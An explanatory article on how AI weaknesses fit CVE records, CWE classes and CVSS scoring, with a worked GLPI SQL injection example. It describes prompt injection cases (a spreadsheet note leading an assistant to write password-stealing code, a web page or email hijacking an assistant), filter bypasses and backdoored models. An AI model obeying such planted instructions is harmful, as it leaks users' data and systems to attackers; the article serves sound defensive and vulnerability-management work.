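# How machine learning weaknesses such as LLM output injection and model extraction fit existing vulnerability records

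## What are vulnerability records, and what are output injection and model extraction?

A vulnerability record is a public entry that describes one security flaw in a product. Security teams read these records to learn which of the programs they run have known flaws, how serious each flaw is and which version fixes it. Four linked systems supply this information. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each flaw an identifier, so people know they are discussing the same one. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) catalogues types of flaws. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) turns a few judgements about a flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US government, republishes CVE records and adds scores, weakness classes and product names to some of them.

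The CVE list dates from 1999 and suits conventional programs well, since their flaws lie in faulty code that a new version removes. Weaknesses in machine learning systems fit this pattern to different degrees. In output injection, an application passes a language model's text to something that acts on it, such as a command interpreter, so anyone who can influence the text can also influence what the interpreter does. In model extraction, someone copies a model by sending it queries and learning from the answers.

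### One flaw from discovery to database

GLPI is a free program that organisations use to keep track of their computers and other IT equipment. Small programs on those computers report to a GLPI server, which looks up each machine in a database by its identifier. To do this, GLPI inserts the identifier into a command written in SQL, the standard database language. Unless the program first neutralises characters such as quotation marks, an attacker can send an identifier containing text that the database will read as a command. This flaw is called SQL injection, and it is one of the oldest in web software.

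GLPI had a neutralising function, but it failed in one case. *Pre-authentication SQL injection to RCE in GLPI (CVE-2025-24799/CVE-2025-24801)* (rz, 2025) explains that the function handled text and lists, but one request format delivered the identifier as a different type of value, which passed through unchanged. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore read its database without logging in. rz, a researcher at the security company Lexfo, dates the discovery to 25 December 2024 and the report to GLPI's developers to 28 January 2025. The developers confirmed the flaw the same day.

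The flaw then needed an identifier. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign one, and under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) each CNA works within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers who cover their own products; others are researchers, coordination centres or companies that run bug bounties. A supplier that is not a CNA can apply to MITRE, the organisation that maintains the CVE list and also acts as the CNA of last resort. The finder can apply there too if the supplier refuses or does not answer. In this case the CNA was GitHub, the code-hosting service through which Lexfo had sent its report, and the identifier was CVE-2025-24799. GitHub had reserved it on 23 January, five days before the report, which suggests that it keeps a stock of identifiers ready. (Which flaws qualify for an identifier is a question with its own detailed rules.)

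GLPI's developers released the patched version, 10.0.18, on 12 February. rz published the technical details on 12 March, and GitHub published the CVE record on 18 March. So working instructions for the attack were public for six days before the CVE record was, though the patch was already a month old.

The CVE Program's short record, *GLPI allows unauthenticated SQL injection through the inventory endpoint* (2025), contains a three-sentence description, the affected versions (10.0.0 up to but not including 10.0.18), a link to the supplier's advisory, the weakness class CWE-89 and a CVSS score of 7.5 (High). GLPI (2025) published the same class and score in its advisory. The organisation that maintains a product normally scores the product's flaws, or has someone else do it, and an outside assessor may never check the score.

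Two US government bodies then added to the entry. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that sponsors the CVE Program, attached an assessment within half an hour, using SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a decision tree that yields an action instead of a score. CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was partial. It entered "none" for exploitation, although rz had published a demonstration six days earlier and SSVC has a separate value for flaws with a public demonstration.

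NVD published its copy within the hour. According to NVD, its staff then "enrich" a record by reading the references, assigning a CWE class, adding a CVSS score if the record lacks one, and attaching a standardised product name. GitHub had already supplied the class and the score for this record. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-24799* (2025) shows that the product name was added on 31 July, more than four months after publication. NVD has since narrowed the set of records it enriches.

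A missing product name matters because software often reads these records. An organisation's scanning tools compare its installed products with the names in the database and raise an alert when they find a match. NVD also describes a US government programme that combines CVE identifiers with product names to automate this work and check compliance with federal security requirements. A tool that relied only on NVD's product names would have missed the GLPI flaw until the end of July, although administrators who subscribed to GLPI's own advisories would have known about it in March.

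### Weakness, vulnerability and attack

The record systems depend on the distinction between a weakness and a vulnerability, though people often use the words interchangeably. A weakness is a type of flaw, described without reference to a particular product. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2025-24799* (2025) reproduces the CWE wording for one example, CWE-89, in which a product builds an SQL command from outside input and fails to neutralise the special elements in it. A vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in an actual product. The CVE Program adds that someone must be able to exploit it, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. CWE therefore has one entry for SQL injection, and CVE has a separate record for each product flaw of that kind.

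An attack is an action, and it may use several vulnerabilities in turn. rz first used the SQL flaw to read GLPI's database and took a stored token that gave access to another user's account. From an administrator's account, a second flaw, in PDF export, then made it possible to run code on the server. The second flaw has its own record, CVE-2025-24801, but no record describes the whole chain because the system has no type of record for chains.

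### How the CVSS base score works

FIRST, a US non-profit of security incident response teams, owns CVSS. GitHub scored the GLPI flaw with version 3.1, whose main number is the base score. This score covers the features of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users. An analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and each value has a numerical constant, except those for Scope.

| Metric | What the analyst judges | Values and constants |
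|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; Low 0.62 (0.68 if Scope is Changed); High 0.27 (0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
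| User Interaction (UI) | Whether some other person must take part | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses into components under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed (no constant; it selects the equation) |
| Confidentiality (C) | Disclosure of information | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | Unauthorised changes to information | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
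| Availability (A) | Loss of the affected component itself | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

The calculation first combines the three kinds of harm into an impact sub-score (ISS), then works out impact and exploitability separately, and adds them.

- ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact, if Scope is Unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
- Impact, if Scope is Changed = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵
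- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score, if Scope is Unchanged = Roundup(Minimum(Impact + Exploitability, 10))
- Base score, if Scope is Changed = Roundup(Minimum(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10))

Roundup rounds up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0, however easy the attack is. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or higher as Critical.

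Analysts publish their choices as a vector, a string that lets anyone repeat the calculation. GitHub's vector for the GLPI flaw includes AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, which means Attack Vector Network, Attack Complexity Low, and None for both Privileges Required and User Interaction. It also gives Scope as Unchanged, Confidentiality as High, and Integrity and Availability as None. Most of these values follow from the facts, because the attack works over a network, needs no account and involves no other person. A couple depend on FIRST's conventions. GLPI's inventory feature is off by default, but FIRST tells analysts to assume the configuration in which the attack works, so Attack Complexity stays Low. Scope is Unchanged even though the harm falls on a database, because FIRST counts a database that serves only one application as part of that application.

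With those values, ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1) = 0.56, and Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. The sum is 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-24799* (2025) gives matching sub-scores of 3.6 for impact and 3.9 for exploitability.

This flaw already has the highest possible exploitability, which contributes about 3.9 points before the Scope multiplier. The rest of the score has to come from harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, where each additional High rating adds less. One High gives an impact sub-score (ISS) of 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91.

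The arithmetic is exact, but a single judgement about the inputs can still change a score considerably. FIRST asks analysts to score the reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. GitHub scored only reading the database. An analyst who thought the stolen token could reasonably lead to control of the whole application might have entered High for all three kinds of harm. Impact would then be 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873, the sum 9.760 and the score 9.8, which is Critical. If the analyst had instead kept GitHub's impact values but treated the database as a separate component, the Scope Changed equations would give 1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.51, or 8.6 after rounding up.

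The constants have no physical meaning either. The FIRST committee responsible for CVSS agreed on severity bands for real vulnerabilities, then worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its results matched the bands. The committee accepted errors of up to 0.5, so a gap of a few tenths between two scores is weak evidence that one flaw is worse than the other.

### What version 4.0 changed

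FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, though many records, including GLPI's, still carry 3.1 scores. FIRST's specification for the new version, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), splits the old Attack Complexity metric in two. Attack Complexity now covers only the defences that an attacker must get around. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that the attack needs but that weren't put there for security, such as winning a race between two processes. An attack that works only on some attempts because of such a condition is scored as Present for Attack Requirements, and the number of attempts no longer affects Attack Complexity.

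User Interaction now has three values. It is Passive when the victim does nothing unusual, such as opening a web page where an attacker has planted something. It is Active when the victim must take a specific, conscious step, such as submitting a particular string or clicking through a security warning. Version 3.1 put both under Required. FIRST also clarified that an account anyone can create generally does not count as a privilege under Privileges Required.

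CVSS version 4.0 removed the Scope metric. Under version 3.1, when harm crossed a security boundary, the analyst scored the impact on whichever component suffered more, the vulnerable one or the other one. Version 4.0 has separate confidentiality, integrity and availability metrics for the vulnerable system and for "subsequent systems", meaning anything outside it that the attack harms, so the vector now shows where the damage falls.

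FIRST also replaced the equations with a lookup table. It sorted some 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups of similar severity, asked experts to compare the groups, and put the results in the table. A calculator finds the group to which a vector belongs and adjusts the score slightly for the vector's position within it.

### Severity is not risk

In both versions, the base score measures severity, not risk, a limit that FIRST has stressed repeatedly. INCIBE-CERT's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists this among the main clarifications in version 3.1, and FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) uses it as a section heading. Severity is how bad the flaw is under reasonable worst-case assumptions. Risk also depends on whether anyone is likely to attack and what they would reach if they did.

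The GLPI flaw has the same CVSS base score, 7.5, whether the server is on an isolated network or open to the internet. The estimated chance of an attack can also change from week to week. EPSS, a separate system that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, put the GLPI flaw at 61% on 12 July 2025 and at 53% four days later, according to OpenCVE's history. CVSS has optional metrics for adjusting a score to current threats and a user's own environment, but suppliers typically publish only the base score. FIRST lists monetary losses and the number of customers affected as factors outside CVSS for an organisation to weigh separately.

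### How the attacks on models work

Output injection often begins with prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a language model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The model receives its developer's instructions and the material it is to work on as one sequence of text. Training makes it less likely to act on instructions in the material, but no fixed rule prevents it. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes an example. A user asks a tool to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to collect sensitive details from the user's conversation. The model includes those details in its output, and they end up on the attacker's server.

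Output injection concerns what an application does with the model's output. Suppose an assistant answers questions about a company's sales spreadsheet. When a manager asks for the average sale in May, the model writes a line of Python to compute it, and the application runs the line and shows the result. Now suppose a supplier who can edit the spreadsheet types a note into a cell telling the assistant to add code that copies the server's passwords to an outside address. If the model complies, the application runs that code with all of the application's permissions. The note is the prompt injection, and the output injection happens when the application runs the code without checking it. A malicious user could also ask the assistant for the harmful code directly, without the note.

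Model output can also go to destinations other than a Python interpreter. OWASP lists system shells, browsers that run JavaScript from a chatbot's answer, databases that receive model-written SQL, file paths and email templates. It calls the underlying weakness improper output handling and recommends treating the model like any other user, whose input the application has to check. This closely resembles the GLPI case, where a program also trusted text that an outsider could shape. The old remedy of neutralising special characters only partly carries over, because it works when the application expects a piece of data, such as a name or an identifier. In another of OWASP's examples, a user asks a database assistant to delete every table, and the model writes a well-formed command to do so. The command has no stray quotation mark to neutralise, so the application has to limit which commands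 it will run at all.

Model extraction recovers a model from its answers to ordinary queries, with no interpreter or malformed input involved. For example, a lender's online service might use a logistic regression with two yes-or-no inputs to estimate the probability p that a customer will default. The model computes b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts the result into p. The lender keeps b, w₁ and w₂ secret, but anyone can reverse the conversion, because ln(p / (1 − p)) gives back the original sum. Suppose a customer sends three queries. With both inputs at 0, the service returns 0.119, which converts to −2, so b = −2. With only the first input at 1, it returns 0.269, which converts to −1, so w₁ = 1. With only the second at 1, it returns 0.731, which converts to 1, so w₂ = 3. These three queries reveal the entire model, to within rounding. A model of this type with 100 inputs would take 101 queries.

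A large language model has billions of parameters, too many for anyone to solve for in this way, so people usually copy its behaviour instead. They send it many prompts, keep the answers, and train another model to produce similar ones. This technique is called distillation, and companies commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a form of model extraction when someone does it without permission. The copy is approximate, and its quality depends on the number and choice of prompts and on how much each answer reveals. If the lender's service had returned only "approve" or "refuse", for example, the customer would have needed many more than three queries to work out the same numbers.

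Each individual request in both examples is one that an honest customer might send. A supplier can make copying slower or more expensive by rounding the probabilities, capping the number of queries or looking for unusual patterns across an account. None of these is a repair like GLPI 10.0.18, because the service exists to answer queries.

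## When does a weakness in an AI system get a CVE record?

A weakness in an AI system gets a CVE record on the same terms as any other weakness. A CNA has to judge that it is a vulnerability in a publicly available product, and someone has to make it public. Output injection usually qualifies easily, because an application that runs a model's text unchecked has an ordinary flaw that its developer can fix. Flaws in a model itself are harder to handle, because often nobody knows how to repair them, many other models share them, and security specialists disagree about whether a record would help.

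### What a CNA has to decide

The CVE Program's current rules for CNAs, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. Their definition of a vulnerability covers exploitable harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" is useful for AI products because their suppliers can't list everything a model must never do. For example, a note in a spreadsheet should not be able to copy a server's passwords, even if there is no written policy against it.

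A CNA should assign an identifier, whether or not a fix exists, if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within its scope. It must not decide based on the type of technology alone, and the Program lists AI and machine learning among its examples. If a CNA still can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign the identifier so that people debating the issue have a name for it. Most of these provisions use the word "should", which the Program defines as a recommendation, so two CNAs can reach different decisions on similar flaws without breaking a rule.

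A chatbot's wrong answer to a history question has no security impact, so it gets no CVE record. A CNA also should not treat a well-documented setting as a vulnerability when an authorised user chose to change it. For example, if the spreadsheet assistant ships with code execution switched off and the manual warns administrators what will happen if they turn it on, an attack that depends on it being on would probably get no record. If the assistant ships with code execution switched on and open to attack, the CNA should normally treat the default as a vulnerability, though it may decline if the default is well documented and widely known.

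Model extraction fits the definition less clearly. The lender's three secret numbers leaked through its service's answers, so it lost the confidentiality of something it meant to protect, which looks like a violation of an implicit policy. But the service worked as the lender intended, and customers gained access only to the answers. The CVE list has a record for the copying of a model in Proofpoint's email filter, but another CNA could reasonably refuse to issue one for the lender's service.

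### How many identifiers, and for which product

The CVE Program aims to assign one identifier to each vulnerability, and it treats two flaws as separate if developers can fix them independently. Suppose ten companies build spreadsheet assistants on the same language model, and all ten products run the code the model generates without checking it. If they all use the same library to run the code, they share one identifier because the vulnerable code is the same. If each company wrote its own execution step, each product should get its own identifier.

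Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. Otherwise, a single identifier covers all of them. In the ten-company example, the functionality is the language model's ability to write code. A developer can use it fairly safely by running the code in an isolated environment that holds no passwords, so the records belong to the applications. If someone showed that there was no safe way to use the model's output, the model would get a single record instead. This counting rule therefore often determines whether the applications or the model get the record, depending on what people accept as a "secure way".

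CNAs sometimes put more than one vulnerability under a single identifier. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August, one CNA had been grouping several vulnerabilities in one record and cited rising volumes as a reason. Board members objected that this breaks security tools that track vulnerabilities individually. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September describe a plan to replace "should" with "must" in the relevant provisions, subject to a one-week vote.

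### Hosted services

Many language models run only on their supplier's servers, so customers have no patch to apply and the supplier can repair a flaw before anyone outside hears of it. A hosted model can still have a CVE record, because the CVE rules against deciding eligibility by technology alone also cover cloud services. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should publish the flaw and assign an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk. A supplier that judges the harm to be small can repair a hosted model without publishing the flaw and still comply with the rules.

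Version 4.0 of the rules, which the CVE Program brought into force in August 2024, required the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" on a record whose affected products exist only as fully hosted services. From the tag, a security team can tell that it will not find the product on its own machines. Some suppliers already publish such records. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 11 December discuss Google's "No Action CVEs", which Google modelled on a Microsoft initiative from June of that year. These records document cloud flaws that customers can't fix but may still want to know about, for instance to check whether an attacker reached their data while the flaw was open.

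In August 2024, members of the CVE Program's AI Working Group noted that suppliers often update AI services daily or faster, and asked how a record could name the affected version, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for that month. The current rules partly address this by letting a CNA identify an affected product by dates as well as by version numbers. A date range would show a customer when a hosted model was vulnerable, though the customer could rarely check it independently.

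### What changed from the 2020 rules

The CVE Program's earlier *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) left more to each CNA. They stated that the Program had no strict definition of a vulnerability and mostly left the question to the CNA's discretion. Four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which runs the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, then tested those rules on machine learning in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). The paper also describes the later provisions on counting and assignment.

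| Question | 2020 rules | Rules since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is a vulnerability? | No strict definition; mostly the CNA's discretion | A written definition, with a list of things that should not count |
| What if the supplier accepts that a flaw is a vulnerability? | Everyone else had to accept it too | Other CNAs should agree |
| Does it matter who runs the product? | Yes; some provisions depended on whether customers controlled it | A CNA can't refuse only because the product is a cloud service or uses AI |
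| What if many products use the same insecure functionality? | One identifier if no secure way to use it exists; otherwise one per vulnerable product | The same |

The supplier also gained a formal right to decide first. *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of We Speak CVE, a podcast on the CVE Program, presents this "right of refusal" as new in version 4.0.

### CERT/CC's test case: a flaw in gradient descent

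Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. They excluded ordinary bugs in machine learning libraries, such as a memory error in Google's TensorFlow, because the CVE system already handled those. Their main example was a note that CERT/CC had published under its own number, VU#425163, without a CVE identifier.

The note concerns gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. A developer measures the network's errors on some examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce them, makes those changes and repeats the process many times. An attacker can similarly calculate a small change to a picture that makes the network's answer worse, which produces an adversarial input. According to the note, such inputs can make any classifier trained by gradient descent give a wrong answer.

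The 2020 rules offered three grounds for calling a weakness a vulnerability. One was that the product's owner accepted it as one, but gradient descent has no owner. Spring and colleagues compared gradient descent with MD5, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file. MD5 has a CVE record because attackers learned to make different files with the same fingerprint, and a standards body maintains its specification. The basic training method for neural networks, however, dates from the 1980s and has many variants, so the closest thing to an owner would be the researchers who first described it.

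The other two grounds worked better. A CNA should call a flaw a vulnerability if it violates a product's security policy, and Spring and colleagues suggested that a classifier's acceptable error rates could serve as such a policy. Suppose an airport accepts a scanner that misses one weapon in a thousand. An attacker who can get a weapon past the scanner every time has broken that policy, even if the scanner's average error rate on ordinary luggage stays the same. A CNA could also rely on evidence of harm. Some systems trained by gradient descent have a security role, and the researchers thought that was enough when combined with the CNA's discretion.

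The next step was to decide how many identifiers to assign. Careless handling of decimal numbers causes vulnerabilities in many programs, but programmers know how to handle such numbers safely, so each affected program gets its own identifier. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so the counting rule called for one identifier for the method itself, as with MD5. The other requirements were easily met because the note was public, the method was publicly available and the case fell within CERT/CC's scope. By the letter of the rules, VU#425163 qualified for a CVE identifier.

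Several analysts at CERT/CC still opposed assigning a CVE identifier. They thought the note described a weakness class, which belongs in CWE, and gave three main reasons: the method has no owner, attackers can reach some models much more easily than others, and no real fix exists. The lack of a fix matters in practice because many organisations require staff to fix every flaw that has a CVE identifier within a set time. For US federal agencies, an order to patch all known vulnerabilities usually means those in NVD. An identifier for gradient descent would have put such organisations in breach of their own policies, because they could have added only general layers of defence. The researchers' trial CVSS score for the flaw was 10.0, the maximum, which would have added to the pressure on them.

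These reasons are not equally strong. Exposure varies for ordinary flaws too. The GLPI flaw has a record although its inventory feature is off by default, and administrators can check whether they have switched it on. Under the current rules, the lack of a fix is no reason to withhold an identifier. The lack of an owner is a bigger obstacle, because the current procedure first offers the decision to the CNA with the most suitable scope, usually a supplier, and every record must name at least one affected product. A record for gradient descent would also match nearly every neural network in use. As Spring and colleagues noted, no list shows which products use which training algorithms, so a scanning tool would have nothing to look up. They made no final recommendation on whether to assign an identifier, and said it was unclear whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

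### A model fooled by a T-shirt

A trained model is a more natural candidate for a record than a training method. Spring and colleagues called a trained model a "model object", a file of weights that has a version and may stay in use for years, and they considered it fairly clearly a product. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern, designed by other researchers, that hid its wearer from two programs for detecting people in images, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. Anyone could download trained versions of both programs, so a record could name particular files. Spring and colleagues called their imaginary record CVE-tee.

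The main gain is better advice. A record for gradient descent could only recommend defence in general, but a security manager who reads about the T-shirt could require uniforms in a guarded area or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is much harder to wear than a printed one. These measures reduce the risk from this attack but don't repair the model.

Deciding which files the record covers is harder. Faster R-CNN first appeared in one programming environment, and other people later rebuilt it in several more. Each version produces its own trained files, which people download and train further on their own data. A small change in the weights may or may not stop the T-shirt from fooling the model, so someone would have to test each version. For the GLPI flaw, a developer could identify the affected versions by reading the code. Spring and colleagues also left open whether the record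 should attach to the software that builds the model or to the images used to train it.

They expected at most several hundred records a year for model objects, compared with about 20,000 CVE identifiers assigned in 2019. That estimate seems hard to reconcile with their observation that an attacker who knows a model's defences can fool any trained model. If every model qualifies for a record, the number of records depends mainly on how many attacks people report. The researchers also worried that academics would see a record as damaging to their reputation and stop sharing their models.

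### NVIDIA's case for keeping records off models

The chip and software company NVIDIA would rule out most such records. Its paper *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* treats a model as a file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it. Frameworks (libraries that load and run models) and applications do everything else. NVIDIA compares attacks on models with SQL injection, where an attacker can extract secrets from a database that is working as designed. The fault lies in the application that let the attacker's query through. The GLPI record follows this logic, since it names GLPI rather than the database program behind it.

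NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. It also asks whether the issue is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it, rather than repeat that a known attack works on all models. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. In model extraction, for example, the model answers queries as intended, and the weakness is that a service allows unlimited queries or returns overly detailed scores. For adversarial inputs, NVIDIA blames the application for failing to detect or limit hostile queries. If a model file runs malicious code when opened, the fault lies with the file format or the framework, and users can remove the risk by switching to a safer format.

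NVIDIA allows one exception, for models that an attacker has backdoored by slipping examples into their training data. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes the model behave as the attacker wants. For example, an image classifier might label pictures correctly unless they contain a certain small mark. The damage sits in one identifiable set of weights, which users can look for and delete. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may deserve a record, though it often prefers checks on where models and data came from. This agrees with the CVE Program's rules, which let a CNA treat a product as a vulnerability if someone has altered it to become malicious.

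NVIDIA's argument is convincing for output injection. The spreadsheet assistant's developer chose to run model-generated code with access to the server's passwords, and only that developer can change this. A record against the model would lead all its other users to look for a fix they don't need.

The second test question has weaker support because it is not in the CVE Program's rules. The MD5 record restates a problem that affects everyone who uses MD5, and the Program cites it as an example of how advances in computing can create new vulnerabilities. The Program has not ruled out such class-wide records, though one can reasonably think they add noise. *No CVE No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, argues that these problems take longer to fix after discovery when they have no identifiers.

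NVIDIA's argument is weakest when only the model's supplier can fix the problem. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, and a researcher finds that a short prompt makes the model repeat patients' medical records from its training data. Application developers can filter the answers, but anyone with the file can run it without the filter. The supplier has to withdraw the file and train a new model, and an identifier would help users know which version to delete. NVIDIA classes this kind of memorisation as a statistical behaviour that applications must manage. Yet it recommends differential privacy as one remedy, and this usually adds noise during training, which application developers don't control.

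The problem is smaller for a hosted model because the same supplier runs both the weights and the service around them. NVIDIA would put the record on the service, but the supplier would be responsible for it even if it were on the model.

NVIDIA's argument can be tested against CVE-2019-8760, a record for Face ID, which unlocks Apple devices by recognising the owner's face. Spring and colleagues report that Apple fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models" and released no details of its response. The case appears to satisfy both of NVIDIA's questions. Face ID exists to tell the owner from other people, so a security flaw in its models is a failure of their intended function. The flaw was also in one company's models, which that company could replace. NVIDIA could fairly answer that the record concerns Face ID, a product that contains models, and not a file of weights alone.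 That reading narrows the dispute to models that suppliers publish on their own for others to build on, where the supplier has no finished product to name in the record.

### The CVE Program's own guidance

The Program has been trying to settle these questions since 2024. Its AI Working Group began as a few informal meetings, and by August its members were collecting examples of hard cases. They thought flaws in AI tools were straightforward, but were less sure whether poor output could ever be a vulnerability, or whether there is one when a company uses a model trained on medical conditions for business decisions. In December a Board member pressed for clear limits, warning that outside organisations might otherwise define the scope of AI records inconsistently.

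The CVE Program was slow to agree on which AI weaknesses should get an identifier. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January describe a document on AI assignments that would guide CNAs once the Board agreed on it. Two weeks later, the group reported on a survey asking its members which specific cases deserved an identifier. The results were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025).

By autumn the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October, the draft aims to clarify when problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files deserve identifiers. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position but leaves room for exceptions. The Board discussed whether to publish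 the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and asked for a precise distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits. It is unclear whether the Program ever published the playbook, which does not appear on the Board's agendas for 5 August, 19 August and 2 September 2026.

The October minutes also give no test for separating a filter bypass from a security flaw. People often talk a chatbot past its safety training or a filter on its answers, and suppliers need to know whether each success is a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's general rules, which only partly settle the question, a CNA should not count the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Version 4.0 of the rules instead made an exception for a product that explicitly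 claims to detect a particular pattern but fails to.

The change in wording could affect which weaknesses get a CVE record. Suppose a supplier advertises that its filter blocks requests for malicious code, and a user gets one through by writing it in a rare language. Under version 4.0, the user could cite the advertisement as grounds for a record. Under the current wording, the user would have a better case if they found that the filter skips every message above a certain length, because that is a bug in the filter's code. However, the exceptions are only examples, so a CNA could still accept the rare-language case.

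Whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability also depends on its consequences. If the user only obtains text that the supplier wanted to withhold, nobody's data or systems have been harmed, and the CNA will probably not consider this a vulnerability. If similar wording hidden in an incoming email makes an email assistant forward its owner's mailbox to a stranger, the attacker has gained access to private data, and the CNA should treat this as a security impact. The flaw to record is then probably that the assistant can send private mail without asking its owner. The developer can fix that, but no fixed rule can guarantee that the model will ignore hidden instructions.

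### When an AI developer is the CNA

An AI developer can become a CNA for its own products, as other software suppliers do. It then normally decides first whether a reported flaw in its model or service is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, it can assign the identifier and write the record, including the affected versions and the type of flaw. The CVE Program advises other CNAs to accept a supplier's finding that a vulnerability exists, but gives no such advice about a finding that none exists.

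This arrangement leaves the decision to the people who know the product best, which is valuable for hosted models because outsiders can't inspect the weights or logs. But a supplier worried about its reputation has a reason to refuse a record, and it can do so by describing a successful attack as expected model behaviour. NVIDIA's argument would often support that description. The incentives are more mixed for model extraction. The supplier is the main victim and its customers may not need to act, so the supplier could reasonably see little point in a public record.

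A supplier's refusal is not final. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines or does not answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. For a flaw that is still private, the finder has to use the Program's dispute procedure if the supplier says that no vulnerability exists, but if the supplier accepts the flaw and chooses not to assign an identifier, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort to assign one. A finder that is itself a CNA with suitable scope can instead assign the identifier directly in this second case. Version 4.0 required the dispute procedure for both kinds of refusal.

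The current rules also require a CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that restrict assigning it or publishing the record. A supplier that is a CNA but doesn't offer this loses its right to decide first whether to assign an identifier. This could help researchers who test commercial models if a supplier tried to make them promise silence before it would accept a report.

AI companies can also take part in the CVE Program by finding flaws in other people's products. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that a CISA official called for closer integration of these companies. In the same article, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecasts that CVE records will rise from 48,171 in 2025 to 70,135 in 2026. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets up a six-month trial for companies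 whose models may find flaws faster than the existing process can absorb them. Participants must supply reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August confirm that the trial operates within the existing rules and scopes. A participant that finds a flaw in a rival's model must therefore report it to the rival, and can't assign the identifier itself, if the rival is a CNA for its own products.

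## Which weakness class fits code execution triggered by model output?

CWE-94 (code injection) usually fits best, because the application's main mistake is running text that an outsider could influence. MITRE, which maintains CWE, recommends this class when an application passes a model's output directly to something that executes code. Other classes cover earlier steps in the same attack, and the CNAs that write the records do not all choose the same class, so searching only one will miss some of these flaws. Model extraction appears to have no class of its own.

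### One attack, several candidate classes

In the spreadsheet example, the application puts the supplier's note into the prompt next to the developer's instructions, and the model writes Python that copies the server's passwords. The application runs the Python without checking it and with permission to read the passwords. The developer could have stopped the attack at several of these steps, and MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* defines a class for most of them.

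| Class | The developer's mistake in this example | The fix it implies |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427 (input used for LLM prompting) | Mixing the supplier's note with the developer's instructions | Check outside text before it enters the prompt, and keep it separate from instructions |
| CWE-1426 (unvalidated generative AI output) | Accepting whatever the model wrote | Check the output against a policy before using it |
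| CWE-94 (code injection) | Running Python that the supplier could influence | Limit what the code can do, isolate it, or don't run it |
| CWE-78 (operating system command injection) | The same, if the model had written a shell command | Replace the shell with a few fixed functions |
| CWE-77 (command injection) | The same, for a command in any language | Restrict which commands the application accepts |
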